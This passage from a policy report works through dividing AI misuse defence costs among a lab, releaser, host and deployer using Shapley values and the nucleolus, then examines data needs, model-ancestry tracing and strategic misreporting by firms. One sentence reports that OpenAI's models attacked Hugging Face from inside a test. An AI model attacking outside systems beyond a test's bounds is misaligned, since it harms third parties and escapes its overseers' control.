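| Releaser, host and deployer, 20 | | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Total | 20 | 46.67 | 21.67 | 11.67 |

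Napel and Welter give a formula that produces the same shares directly from the 15 group costs. Each company's share is an equal split of the total, here 25, plus an adjustment. For each group size below four, the formula subtracts the average cost of the groups that exclude the company from the average cost of those that include it. The adjustment is the sum of these differences divided by the number of companies.

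For the releaser, the averages with and without it are 30 and 6.67 for single companies, 43.33 and 16.67 for pairs, and 66.67 and 30 for groups of three. The differences add up to 86.67, and a quarter of that, 21.67, raises the releaser's share from 25 to 46.67. The lab's differences are 10, 0 and −30, so its share falls from 25 to 20. The lab pays less than an equal share mainly because the other three companies would have caused 80 without it.

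The overlap causes trouble if a regulator replaces the equal splits with fault weights. If the lab were three times as much to blame as the releaser, weights of 3 to 1 would give it 7.5 of the saving instead of 5, so the more careless company would get the larger discount. Guillermo Owen noticed this problem with weighted Shapley values in 1968, and Dehez (2015) calls it an embarrassing fact in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*. Dehez also mentions a remedy by Haeringer, in which a higher weight increases a party's share of positive parts and reduces its share of negative ones. A defence scheme with fault weights would need a similar rule.

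The airport rule does not work here, because it would set the bill at 30, the most that any one company would have caused alone.

### The core and the nucleolus

Most of this bill is harm that the companies make worse for each other, so the reversed core is the natural check. The two columns of figures in the table of groups show its lower and upper limits for each group. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) uses the core as a lower limit of this kind when dividing liability for a failure that spreads through a network, so no group is assigned less liability than its members would have produced by themselves.

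The lab would have caused 20 alone and its removal would save 20, so it must pay exactly 20. The lab and the deployer together must pay at least 30, so the deployer owes at least 10. The releaser and the host must pay at least 60, which leaves at most 20 for the deployer. After checking every group, the core allows these ranges:

| | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
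| Most | 20 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

The companies cannot all pay the least or the most at once, because the total must be 100.

The Shapley shares are in the core. The tightest constraint is on the lab and the deployer, who together must pay at least 30 and actually pay 31.67. Checking was necessary because the Shapley value can fall outside the core, as it did for the Swedish municipalities.

For harms, Dehez's results guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core when every part involving more than one party is positive. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the overlap is −10.

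For a harm, a group's margin is the amount by which its payment exceeds the harm it would have caused alone. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible. Finding it takes three steps.

1. The lab pays 20, because the core allows nothing else.
2. The deployer must pay between 10 and 20. At 15, the lab and the deployer pay 5 more than their minimum, and so do the releaser and the host. Any other figure would leave one of these pairs with a smaller margin.
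3. The releaser and the host have 65 left to pay. The releaser's minimum is 30 and the host's is zero, so the fairest split by this standard puts each of them 17.5 above its minimum.

The result is that the lab pays 20, the releaser 47.5, the host 17.5 and the deployer 15. These shares are close to the Shapley values, even though the two methods are very different. The host pays 4.17 less than under Shapley, the deployer 3.33 more and the releaser 0.83 more.

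### When the core breaks down

This example has a core only because two of the invented figures happen to balance. The lab's overlap with the releaser saves 10, and its work with the deployer adds 10. If its work with the deployer added only 5, the bill would be 95 and removing the lab would save 15. A division in the core would then have to charge the lab at least the 20 it causes by itself but no more than the 15 saved by removing it, so no such division would exist. Under the Shapley value, the lab would pay 17.5.

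A better approach tests the overlap separately. Either model alone would have caused the overlapping 10 in patching costs, so the ordinary facility test applies to them, and the lab can fairly pay anything from 0 to 10. The other 90 consists only of costs that companies cause alone or make worse together. Under the reversed test, the lab should pay between 10 and 20 of it. In total, the lab can pay from 10 to 30.

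The lab's Shapley share of 20 passes both tests, since the lab pays 5 of the overlap and 15 of the rest. The separate tests still work if the lab and the deployer add only 5. A regulator that tested the whole bill at once would rely far too much on the lab's exact figure of 20.

### Equal shares and shares of revenue

Suppose the lab earns 60% of the four companies' combined revenue, the releaser 5%, the host 25% and the deployer 10%. These figures are also invented, but a company that gives its model away would plausibly earn little. The table compares a division by revenue with the other methods. The last column lists the groups that pay less than the cost they would have caused alone.

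| Method | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer | Groups that pay too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for shares, scaled to 100 | 11.8 | 41.2 | 29.4 | 17.6 | Lab; lab and deployer |
| Shapley value | 20 | 46.67 | 21.67 | 11.67 | None |
| Nucleolus | 20 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 15 | None |
| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Releaser; releaser and host; releaser, host and deployer |
| By revenue | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 | Releaser; releaser and host; releaser and deployer; releaser, host and deployer |

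Dividing the bill by revenue charges the lab three times what removing it would save, and charges the releaser a sixth of the cost it would have caused alone. Compared with the Shapley value, dividing by revenue shifts 43.33 of the bill between companies, while equal division shifts 21.67. Equal division is therefore less inaccurate here, even though it ignores all the evidence.

The host pays 25 under both simple methods, which is close to its Shapley share, so it would have little reason to argue about the formula. The choice of formula would matter a great deal to the lab and the releaser.

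### If the open model could not have existed without the lab's

Suppose instead that the releaser trained its model on the output of the lab's model and could not have built it any other way. The attacks and the defence spending stay the same, so the bill is still 100.

The lab is now necessary for the releaser, in Dehez's terms, so any part that includes the releaser but not the lab must be zero. The releaser's 30 and the overlap of −10 combine into a joint part of 20 that needs both companies.

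| Part | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, 20 | 20 | | | |
| Lab and releaser, 20 | 10 | 10 | | |
| Lab and deployer, 10 | 5 | | | 5 |
| Lab, releaser and host, 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| All four, 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The lab's share rises from 20 to 50 and the releaser's falls from 46.67 to 25, although only four of the 15 group costs have changed. The releaser would now have cost nothing alone (previously 30), with the host (60), with the deployer (30) or with both (80). All four costs are for a world without the lab, so nobody could discover the difference by studying the attacks. They would need evidence about how the releaser built its model.

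Under the nucleolus, the lab now pays 41.67, the releaser and the host pay 21.67 each, and the deployer pays 15. The lab's share is 8.33 less than under the Shapley value. The choice between the two rules matters more than before, but still much less than whether the open model depended on the lab's model.

The core has also become much less useful. Every part is now positive, and Dehez reports that in such cases any way of splitting each part among the companies it depends on gives a division in the core. The lab could pay anything from 20 to 100. Equal division and division by revenue are both in the core, although division by revenue broke the limits for four groups when the open model was independent. A lab that objects to a levy on revenue would therefore want to show that the open models it competes with would exist without the lab. If they wouldn't, the levy moves only 20 of the bill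 away from the Shapley shares, and equal division moves 25.

The lab could instead object that the releaser copied its model against its wishes, even though it had taken every reasonable step to prevent this. In that case, the lab's model was necessary for the open model, but the lab is not to blame for it. If a regulator excuses the lab from every part that involves the releaser, and splits each of those parts equally among the other companies it requires, the shares are 25, 41.67, 21.67 and 11.67, which are close to the original Shapley shares.

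The difference of 5 comes from the overlap. In the original case, the lab and the releaser each received half of the saving of 10. When the regulator excuses the lab, the whole saving goes to the releaser. The lab could reasonably ask for its half back, because its 20 still covers patches that protect against both models.

Proving that one model depended on another would therefore settle only part of the dispute. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The lab contributed a lot in this version of the example, but if it could not have prevented the copying, the other three criteria support a charge closer to 25 than to 50.

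### If the releaser cannot pay

In the original case, where the open model was independent, the releaser owes nearly half the bill but earns a twentieth of the companies' revenue, so it may well be unable to pay.

Someone has to cover the missing 46.67. The most obvious solution is to spread it over the other companies in proportion to their own shares. Those shares total 53.33, so raising the full 100 means multiplying each by 1.875. The lab would pay 37.5, the host 40.6 and the deployer 21.9.

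American courts usually divide an insolvent defendant's share this way. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the court in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* divided the loss as if the insolvent parties had never taken part, and rejected an equal split of the shortfall. Defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault therefore paid 20% and 80% of the loss. The paper found equal splits only where the liability itself was divided by head count.

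British electricity suppliers face a similar rule. Under the *Renewables Obligation* scheme run by Ofgem, the energy regulator, suppliers that do not present enough renewable energy certificates must pay into a fund. If some fail to pay, Ofgem can divide the shortfall among the rest. Ofgem's *Renewables obligation late payment distribution 2021 2022* says that the other suppliers had to make up that year's shortfall in proportion to their own obligations. Twenty-seven of the suppliers that missed the deadline had gone into administration or lost their licences.

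The rule applies only when the shortfall passes a threshold. Ofgem's *Renewables obligation late payment distribution 2024 2025* reports that £23.3 million in missing payments was not enough to trigger the rule.

Proportional spreading is easier to defend for electricity suppliers than for AI companies. The suppliers all pay towards the same policy, and no supplier's obligation reflects harm it caused. In the AI example, the lab would pay 37.5 although removing it would save only 20. Its only connection with the releaser is the overlap, which lowers the bill, so the other 17.5 would go towards costs it did nothing to create.

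The lab, host and deployer would also have a complaint as a group. They would pay 100 between them, but removing all three would save only 70, because the releaser would have caused 30 alone. Under any scheme that charges a group no more than its removal would save, at least 30 has to come from elsewhere.

A more careful method charges each part of the releaser's share to the companies that shared that part with it. The host takes on the releaser's 15 of the cost the two caused together, and the host and the deployer split the releaser's 6.67 of the fraud screening. The public covers the remaining 25, which is the releaser's own 30 less its half of the overlap.

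| How to cover the missing share | Lab | Host | Deployer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the others' shares | 37.5 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Equally | 35.6 | 37.2 | 27.2 | 0 |
| By the companies that shared each part | 20 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| By the public | 20 | 21.7 | 11.7 | 46.7 |

Recharging each part makes the three companies pay 75, slightly more than the limit of 70. If the host and the deployer each paid 2.5 less and the public paid 30, the division would pass every test.

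This method seems the best of the four. The host chose to rent out computers for running the open model and could have asked the releaser for insurance or a deposit first, while the lab had no such opportunity. But the host might reasonably object that 40 is a lot to charge a company that would have caused nothing on its own, especially if it took precautions against criminal customers.

If the open model did depend on the lab's model, the argument against proportional spreading would no longer apply. The releaser's missing share would be 25, and spreading it in proportion to the others' shares would bring the lab's total to 66.67, the host's to 20 and the deployer's to 13.33. No group would pay more than its removal would save, because there would have been no bill without the lab.

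### Which results depend on the invented figures

Whether the releaser pays the most depends on the figures and on whether the open model is independent of the lab's. If it is independent, the lab's Shapley share equals the cost the lab would have caused alone, because its half of the overlap cancels out its half of the deployer's part. That cost would have to rise from 20 to more than 46.67 before the lab paid more than the releaser. If the open model depends on the lab's, the lab pays twice as much as the releaser, even though the defenders spent the same amount.

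The host pays more than the deployer because the host and the releaser together add 30, while the lab and the deployer together add 10. If the open model is independent, the deployer would pay more than the host only if the amount it adds with the lab exceeded 30. If the open model is dependent, that threshold is 20. Nobody has measured either amount in the real world, so the example is not evidence that hosts should generally pay more than deployers.

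The Shapley value and the nucleolus are also similar partly by luck. In the original case, the core fixes the lab's payment and lets the deployer's vary by only 10, so the two rules have little room to differ. They can differ more when the core is wide, as it is when the lab is indispensable.

But-for shares collect more than the total cost whenever the costs that companies cause jointly are positive, and the excess is larger when one company is indispensable. The shares add up to 170 in the original case and would add up to 250 if the open model depended on the lab's.

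If the open model depended on the lab's, the Shapley value assigns the lab half of the cost the releaser would have caused alone, a third of the cost the releaser and the host caused together, and a quarter of the cost those two caused with the deployer. As long as these costs are positive, showing dependence raises the lab's share and lowers everyone else's. The releaser, the host and the deployer would therefore all have a reason to argue for dependence, and the lab would have to argue against all three.

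## What information the division would require

The worked example used invented costs. To replace them, a regulator would need records of what companies and defenders did, and estimates of what defence would have cost if some of those companies had not acted. Most of the records exist somewhere, but the regulator would have to produce the estimates almost from scratch.

### What each party would have to disclose

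| Information | Who holds it | Does anyone record it now? | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developers and government testers | For leading models, in varying detail | Yes for open models; for closed ones, only with the lab's help |
| Release dates | Developers and hosts | Yes, for public releases | Public dates easily; dates of internal use only from the lab's logs |
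| Model ancestry | Developers | In part | In part |
| Downloads | Hosts | Yes | Yes, until someone passes a copy on |
| Volumes run | Labs, hosts and deployers | Usually, because customers pay by use | Yes, against bills, but not on private machines |
| Detected misuse | Labs, hosts and incident responders | Unevenly | Single cases yes, totals no |
| Defence spending and its reasons | Defenders | Spending yes, reasons seldom | Invoices yes; the reasons are partly a judgement |

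Anyone can download an open model and repeat a capability test on it. An auditor would need to test a closed model both with and without its safeguards.

A public release date is easy to check, but a model may do harm before then. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so a scheme would also need the date when a lab first ran each model.

For open models, the host has much of the basic information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected download counts and creation dates for 2,942,466 public models. They kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total, for closer study. A defence scheme could start with a similar cut-off, although an attacker needs to download a model only once. Download counts also don't show how often people run a model.

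Hosts and labs know how much computing their customers buy, but those figures don't distinguish attacks from legitimate use. To identify attacks, officials would need reports of detected misuse, which are incomplete. Hilbert points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every published figure is a minimum. A lab with a large monitoring team will also report more misuse than one that doesn't look for it, so a scheme based on raw counts would charge labs more for monitoring.

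A defender such as a hospital can show what it paid for an urgent patch, but the invoice doesn't show whether AI made the patch urgent. The hospital would have to record which flaw or attack prompted the work, and when it would otherwise have done it, at the time it spends the money, because three years later it could only guess.

### How far anyone can trace a model's ancestry

The models' ancestry deserves the most attention because, in the worked example, the lab's share was 20 if the open model was independent of the lab's model and 50 if it was not.

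In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 families of models by hand. They read the technical reports and recorded every model, dataset, benchmark and website that fed into each family, then did the same for the datasets and smaller models they found. They identified 1,161 items and 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps back.

A developer could sign a declaration of its model's ancestry in good faith and still be mistaken. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But OLMo 3 was trained on a dataset that included another set of mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten some of the questions in that set. Anthropic found that Claude 4 was repeating false statements that Claude 3 had generated, because text from the older model had slipped into the training data.

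Published reports also reveal much more about some developers than others. The map for OLMo 3 contains 681 items and the one for Claude 4 contains 56. Hong and colleagues say closed models have smaller maps because their developers disclose less, and a larger proportion of those models' dependencies comes from unnamed sources. A regulator who relied on public documents would find the ancestors of the best-documented models but miss many ancestors of the other models.

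Evidence about ordinary open models is thinner still. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). The first figure overstates the gap, because models trained from scratch have no base model to name. Among the more popular models that Erfan and colleagues studied, about 39% named datasets, which suggests that documentation improves with use. They ran a program that turns a model's public page into a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the part covering topics like limitations and safety risks scored under 20%. These scores count filled-in fields without checking whether the entries are true.

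Better maps could show that one model contributed to another, but not that the releaser needed that particular model to build its own. Some other model could presumably have rewritten OLMo 3's mathematics questions. An auditor can look for evidence of a contribution in training records, but deciding whether it was necessary requires judging what would have happened if the contributor had not existed.

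### How little each company sees

No company in the chain could fill in the whole table. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies don't pass on what they know about risks.

Companies often cannot see the changes that their partners make to the same product. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to a model. Several companies in a supply chain may each add a system prompt that the others cannot see. If the product treats some groups unfairly, none of the companies can tell whose instructions caused it, or whether the combination did. The paper relates this to an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain.

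Developers and users who want to know where a model came from also run into scattered registries and undocumented base models, according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). Tracing a model's use downstream is no easier when another company stands between the lab and the deployer. For example, the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues lists ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. In such an arrangement, the lab may have to ask the host what the deployer is doing.

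That map shows how much an outsider can learn from public sources. Cen and colleagues started with 36 model providers, searched for news and company announcements month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked. But about 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, and the method misses private deals. A regulator could use such a map to decide which companies to question, but not to work out how much any of them owes.

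Companies do keep some records about people outside the company. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey in which 41% of responses mentioned recording information about users, 29% about employees of other organisations, and 9% about other people affected by the system's results. The paper warns that such records can also expose trade secrets, and cites Amazon's use of sellers' sales data to launch competing products. A host that also trains its own models could similarly use a rival's usage figures to compete with it, so the companies should report to the regulator and not to each other.

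Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argued that regulators should require information to flow both down to the companies that need it to meet their legal duties and up to the supplier best placed to fix a fault. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how this might work without full disclosure. Each company would issue signed statements about what went into its model, and a computer could verify them without seeing the company's secrets. Existing formats for such statements are designed for products that have one parent and that anyone can reproduce, so they cannot describe a model that merges several others. Companies also have not agreed on what each should certify or who may read the statements. The paper adds that providers have commercial and legal reasons to stay opaque, so the law would probably have to compel them to share information.

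### Costs that no record contains

Even if all of this worked and a regulator had every record in the table, it would know total defence spending only for the case where everyone acted. The Shapley value also requires the cost for every smaller group. Counting the full group, there are 15 groups for four parties, 1,023 for ten and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. Only the full group has ever existed, so the smaller groups' costs cannot be observed, and even the full group's cost depends on an estimated baseline.

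*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* acknowledges this difficulty. It defines a party's contribution as how much the probability of harm would change if that party's decisions were removed, but calls this quantity a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly. One substitute it suggests is replaying an AI agent's logged actions with one component changed. Investigators could do this for a single failed agent, but they cannot do the same for a country's hospital budgets.

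The worked example put the bill at 30 in a world with labs, hosts and deployers but no open releases. Analysts could estimate that figure by modelling the attacks. They would list the main types of attack, work out which products can perform each step, remove the open models and judge what the attackers would do instead. The estimate depends heavily on that last judgement. Suppose defenders spend 60 on attacks that use open models. If none of the attackers would have found a substitute, removing the open models saves 60. If half of the spending would still have been necessary because attackers switched to closed models, it saves 30. Analysts can test whether a closed model is capable of a step, but not how many criminals would have got past its safeguards.

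The regulator could also ask people who deal with attacks, such as incident responders and insurers, for the lowest and highest plausible figures for what the world would have spent without open releases. If they answer separately, the spread of their answers would at least show how much they disagree. But forecasters usually earn trust by being right, and nobody will ever find out the true figure. The regulator could instead test its experts on related questions whose answers will become known, such as how many attacks next quarter will involve an open model, and give more weight to those who do well.

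The gap between release dates allows something closer to an experiment. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months, during which defenders face the closed model but no open equivalent. If defenders spend 8 a month during the gap and 12 a month afterwards, the open release seems to have added 4 a month.

There are several reasons to doubt the 4. Defenders who expect an open model may spend early, which would overstate the cost of the gap and understate the cost of the release. Organisations that set annual budgets may respond months late, other labs release models in the meantime, and older open models are still in circulation. Staggered dates also cover very few groups. If the lab acted first, then the releaser, the host and the deployer, only four of the 15 possible groups ever occurred: the lab, the lab and releaser, those two and the host, and all four.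 The Shapley value averages over all 24 orders in which the four could join, but only one of those orders occurred.

Combining the three methods might show whether the bill without open releases is nearer 30 or 60, but it probably could not distinguish 30 from 35.

### What sampling can and cannot save

With thirty parties, nobody can go through every order of joining. The usual solution is to draw orders at random, calculate the party's added cost in each, and take the average. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of orders that is always enough:

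m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

Here r is the range between the party's smallest and largest possible added cost, e is the largest acceptable error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. If added costs span a range of 100 and the regulator wants to be within 1 with 95% confidence, m is about 18,450 orders. Halving the error to 0.5 takes four times as many, about 73,800. To be 95% confident of being within 1 for all thirty parties at once, the regulator would need about 35,450.

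*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) bounds the error when either the range or the variance of a party's added costs is known. It improves these bounds with stratified sampling, which divides the possibilities into classes and samples from each.

The number of sampled orders needed to estimate one party's share doesn't depend on how many parties there are. With ten parties, sampling is unnecessary because a computer can work through all 1,023 groups. With thirty, 18,450 orders is far fewer than the roughly one billion possible groups. But each order requires two cost estimates, one for the group already present when the party joins and one for that group with the party added. The regulator would therefore need up to 36,900 estimates to settle a single company's share, nearly all of them for situations that never occurred. Sampling doesn't provide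 these estimates, so it is useful only to someone who already has a model that can produce a cost for any group.

Errors in that model carry over into the result. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on choosing what text to give a language model, proves that the total error is, with high probability, no more than the sampling error plus twice the largest error in any group's figure. If sampling contributes 1 and each group's cost may be wrong by 5, the limit is 11. Sampling a million more orders would bring the limit closer to 10 but not below it.

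### How a wrong cost changes the shares

With four parties, one can follow each error exactly. The table shows what happens when an investigator overestimates one group's cost by 12.

| Group whose cost is 12 too high | Each member's share | Each other party's share |
|---|---|---|
| One party | +3 | −1 |
| Two parties | +1 | −1 |
| Three parties | +1 | −3 |
| All four | +3 | |

Under the Shapley formula, an error in the cost of a single party or of all four moves each member's share by a quarter of the error, while an error in the cost of a pair or a trio moves it by a twelfth. An error in a trio's cost has a larger effect on the party left out, whose share moves by a quarter of the error in the opposite direction.

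In the worked example, the releaser alone would have cost 30. If an investigator had put this at 42, the releaser's share would have risen from 46.67 to 49.67, and the other three companies would each have paid 1 less.

The weights also explain why it mattered so much whether the open model depended on the lab's. That dependence added 30 to the lab's share, 20 of it because the bill that would have arisen without the lab fell from 80 to zero. A regulator that can pay for only two careful studies of each company should estimate what the bill would have been without that company and what it would have been with that company alone.

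If the errors in the 14 hypothetical costs were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and a typical error of 10 in each cost would typically make each share wrong by about 4.6. If every error pushed a share in the same direction, that share could be wrong by 15. Errors that come from one model of attacks are likely to be related. For instance, an analyst who overestimates how easily criminals switch to closed models will overstate the cost of many groups that include the lab but not the releaser.

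### Dividing a bill when some costs are missing

Game theorists have studied what to do when nobody knows the cost of some groups. They call this a partly known or incomplete game.

The simplest approach is to leave out the groups whose costs are unknown. The formula that Napel and Welter used compares the average cost of groups with and without a company, one group size at a time. *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) describes Willson's version, the reduced Shapley value, which skips any group size for which the costs are unknown. Suppose investigators in the worked example know the exact cost for each company alone, each trio and all four together, but not for any of the six pairs. Under the reduced value, the lab pays 20, the releaser 40, the host 23.33 and the deployer 16.67.

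This has the same effect as setting the cost of every pair to the same number, such as zero, so it is less neutral than it looks. Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, objects to filling gaps with zeros because they may not fit the known figures. Zeros don't fit here, because the releaser alone costs 30 and any pair that includes it should cost at least that much.

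Housman gives a more striking example, in which six players share a gain of 120 and the gains for groups of three or four are unknown. The reduced value gives the first player 41. But if combining two separate groups never lowers their total gain, the missing figures can take only one set of values, and the player's share is then 62. Even under the weaker assumption that adding a player never reduces the gain, the first player should receive at least 46.

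A better method is to work out the shares for each set of values the missing costs could have. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) formulates the problem this way. In the worked example, if the only assumption is that the bill never falls when another company acts, the releaser and the host together must cost at least 30, the releaser's own cost, and at most 70, the cost of those two with the lab. Similar limits for the other five pairs give a range for each share.

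| | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with all 15 costs | 20 | 46.67 | 21.67 | 11.67 |
| Reduced value without the pairs | 20 | 40 | 23.33 | 16.67 |
| Lowest share that fits the nine known costs | 13.33 | 40 | 16.67 | 8.33 |
| Highest share that fits them | 24.17 | 50.83 | 27.50 | 19.17 |

The reduced value puts the releaser at the bottom of its range. The ranges show that the releaser owes the most, but not whether the lab owes more than the host, or the host more than the deployer. This uncertainty remains even with nine perfectly accurate figures, which no real investigator would have.

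The ranges can also guide further research. The widest limits are on the joint cost of the releaser and the host, and a study that established this cost would reduce the width of every company's range from 10.83 to 7.50. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) models this process of learning further values, and *A Partially Defined Game with Costs* (2024) adds a cost for each investigation and proposes a rule for when to stop. A crude rule for a defence bill would be to stop when the next study costs more than the amount it could shift between companies.

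### When to stop at roles

If thirty companies fall into four roles, the regulator can divide the bill among the roles with 15 cost estimates instead of a billion. It could then divide each role's share among its members using a recorded measure, such as the volume each host ran. This is cruder than calculating a Shapley value for each company, but it is easier to defend when the uncertainty about each company is larger than the differences between them. Suppose an analyst's best estimates are 11 for one host and 9 for another, and either could be wrong by 5. The analyst can't tell which host should pay more, so charging both 10 is easier to justify than charging 11 and 9.

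Dividing the cost only by role is harder to justify when the records are detailed enough to distinguish between companies in the same role. If one host's logs show that most of the criminal traffic ran on its machines, the other hosts should not pay an equal share.

The shares for roles should be rough as well. Given the nine known costs, a regulator could defend charging labs 20, releasers 45, hosts 20 and deployers 15, because all four figures lie within their ranges. It could not justify charging deployers 11.67 rather than 12 or 15. A deployer might still ask why it should pay 15 when 8.33 fits the evidence equally well.

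The regulator could respond by charging every role only the lowest share that fits. In the example, this would raise 78.33 and leave the public to pay 21.67. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* gives some support for this, because when investigators cannot trace responsibility to a party, it assigns that responsibility to the institutions that could have closed the gap through standards or monitoring but failed to. Charging the lowest shares would protect companies from paying more because the regulator lacks information. But companies hold most of the missing records, and taxpayers would pay for every record that companies failed to keep.

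## How parties could manipulate their shares, and whether they would still reduce risk

Companies that hold the records used to divide costs can profit from falsifying them, and they can also reorganise their businesses to lower their shares under the formula. Even an honest company may take too few precautions, because it usually pays only part of the cost it could prevent.

### A procedure in which lying does not pay

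The best-known result on honest reporting comes from Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*. They considered a provider that knows what it would cost to serve any group of customers, but not how much each customer would pay. Customers might understate what the service is worth to them in the hope of a lower charge. The Shapley value leads to a procedure that makes this pointless:

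1. Each customer reports the most it would pay.
2. The provider calculates everyone's Shapley share and drops any customer whose share is higher than its report.
3. It recalculates the shares for the customers who are left, and repeats this until all of them have offered at least their share.

An early version of *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) gives an example in which serving one customer costs 3, serving two costs 5 and serving three costs 6. The service is worth 4 to the first customer and 1.20 to each of the others. If all three were served, each would pay 2, so the second and third customers drop out and the first pays 3. If those two had both claimed a value of 4, they would have been served, but each would have paid 2 for a service worth 1.20 to them.

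The procedure works because each new customer adds less to the cost than the one before (3, then 2, then 1). When added costs fall this way, nobody's Shapley share goes down when someone else leaves, so a customer who drops out never misses a lower price. Customers also cannot gain by lying as a group. Under the nucleolus, a customer's share can go down when someone else leaves, so neither result is guaranteed.

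However, the procedure sometimes turns away customers who should be served. Suppose the service is worth just under 3 to one customer, just under 2.50 to another and just under 2 to the third. Together they value it at almost 7.50, and serving all three would cost 6. But the third customer drops out at a charge of 2. The charge then rises to 2.50, so the second drops out, and then to 3, so the first does too. Nobody is served, and a gain of almost 1.50 is lost.

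Green, Kohlberg and Laffont showed in 1976 that if customers do best by being honest, no procedure can both cover the cost exactly and always serve the right customers. Moulin and Shenker build on this result. They prove that, among the procedures that cover the cost and leave groups unable to gain by lying, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss. A provider could instead rank three customers and charge the lowest-ranked 3, the next 2 and the highest-ranked 1. If the service is worth just under 3 to each of them, the lowest-ranked customer drops out. The next customer then has to pay 3 and drops out too, and so does the last. The loss is almost 3, twice the worst case under the Shapley value.

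A provider that always wants to serve the right customers has to accept a deficit and loses its protection against customers who coordinate their claims. Under the procedure that Moulin and Shenker study for this purpose, the second and third customers in the first example can both claim that the service is worth 4 to them. All three customers then pay 1 each for the service, and the provider has to cover the remaining 3.

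### Whether AI companies fit the theorem

*Strategyproof Explainable AI* (Norman, 2022) applies the result to taxes on algorithms that harm people outside the firm, such as pricing software that learns to keep prices high. A regulator would describe the algorithms by their features, such as whether they react to a recent price cut, and use the Shapley value to divide the harm among those features. Firms can disguise a feature to make it look unimportant, but Norman argues that this tax would give them no reason to, whether they act alone or in groups.

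Norman assumes, as Moulin and Shenker do, that the regulator knows the cost function and that firms hide only how much a feature is worth to them. The model leaves out the possibility that disguising a feature could also mislead the regulator about how much harm it does. For AI defence costs, this deception is the main problem, because the labs, hosts and deployers hold much of the evidence a regulator would use to estimate the cost function.

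The second assumption also fits poorly, because AI companies often make each other's effects worse, and the cost each one adds then rises as the group grows. In the methods Norman considers, each feature adds the same amount of harm whatever the other features are, so there is no jointly caused harm to argue about.

Suppose a defence bill of 100 arises only if a lab and a host both operate, each has a business worth 45, and a regulator uses the procedure to decide which of them may stay in the market. If both are honest, each faces a charge of 50 and drops out. If the host claims that its business is worth 60, only the lab drops out. The host alone causes no cost, so it pays nothing and keeps the 45 it would have lost by being honest. Moulin and Shenker left costs that rise in this way for future work.

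The theorem does fit hospitals that share an incident-response team. The team's price list would show the cost of serving any group of hospitals, and only the hospital itself would know how much it valued the service.

### Lying about costs

False statements about costs can work even when the liar gains nothing directly. In an example from *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (2026), three customers share the cost of service visits, and one visit can serve everyone who is free at the time. Suppose a visit costs 100, and the customers are free from noon to 2, from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 5. Two visits are enough. Under the nucleolus, the first and third customers pay 100 each and the second pays nothing, because the second can share a visit with either of them.

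If the first and third customers understate their hours, so that the first no longer appears to overlap with the second, the charges become 100, 50 and 50. The third customer saves 50, the first loses nothing, and the second, who reported honestly, pays 50 more. Under the Shapley value, the combined charge for the first and third falls from 166.67 to 150, so the third could compensate the first and still save money. Two AI companies could similarly agree on what to tell a regulator about how their products work together.

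Audits with penalties are the usual answer. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) derives a condition for another Shapley division. If a lie gains G when nobody detects it, an audit takes place with probability α, and the penalty is Π, honesty is the best policy when

(1 − α)G ≤ αΠ.

In the worked example, the open releaser could cut its charge from 46.67 to 25 by falsely claiming that it had needed the lab's model to build its own. To deter this lie, which gains 21.67, the penalty must be at least 65 if the regulator audits one claim in four. If it audits one in ten, the penalty must be at least 195, which an organisation that gives its model away might never be able to pay. These figures assume that every audit exposes the lie, but a model's ancestry is among the hardest things to audit. The lab may be a better safeguard than the auditor, since it would pay more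 if the claim succeeded and so has a reason to dispute it.

### Splitting one company into several

A company can change its share without lying. Suppose the host moves half its machines into a second company. The bill is still 100, and attackers can use either company.

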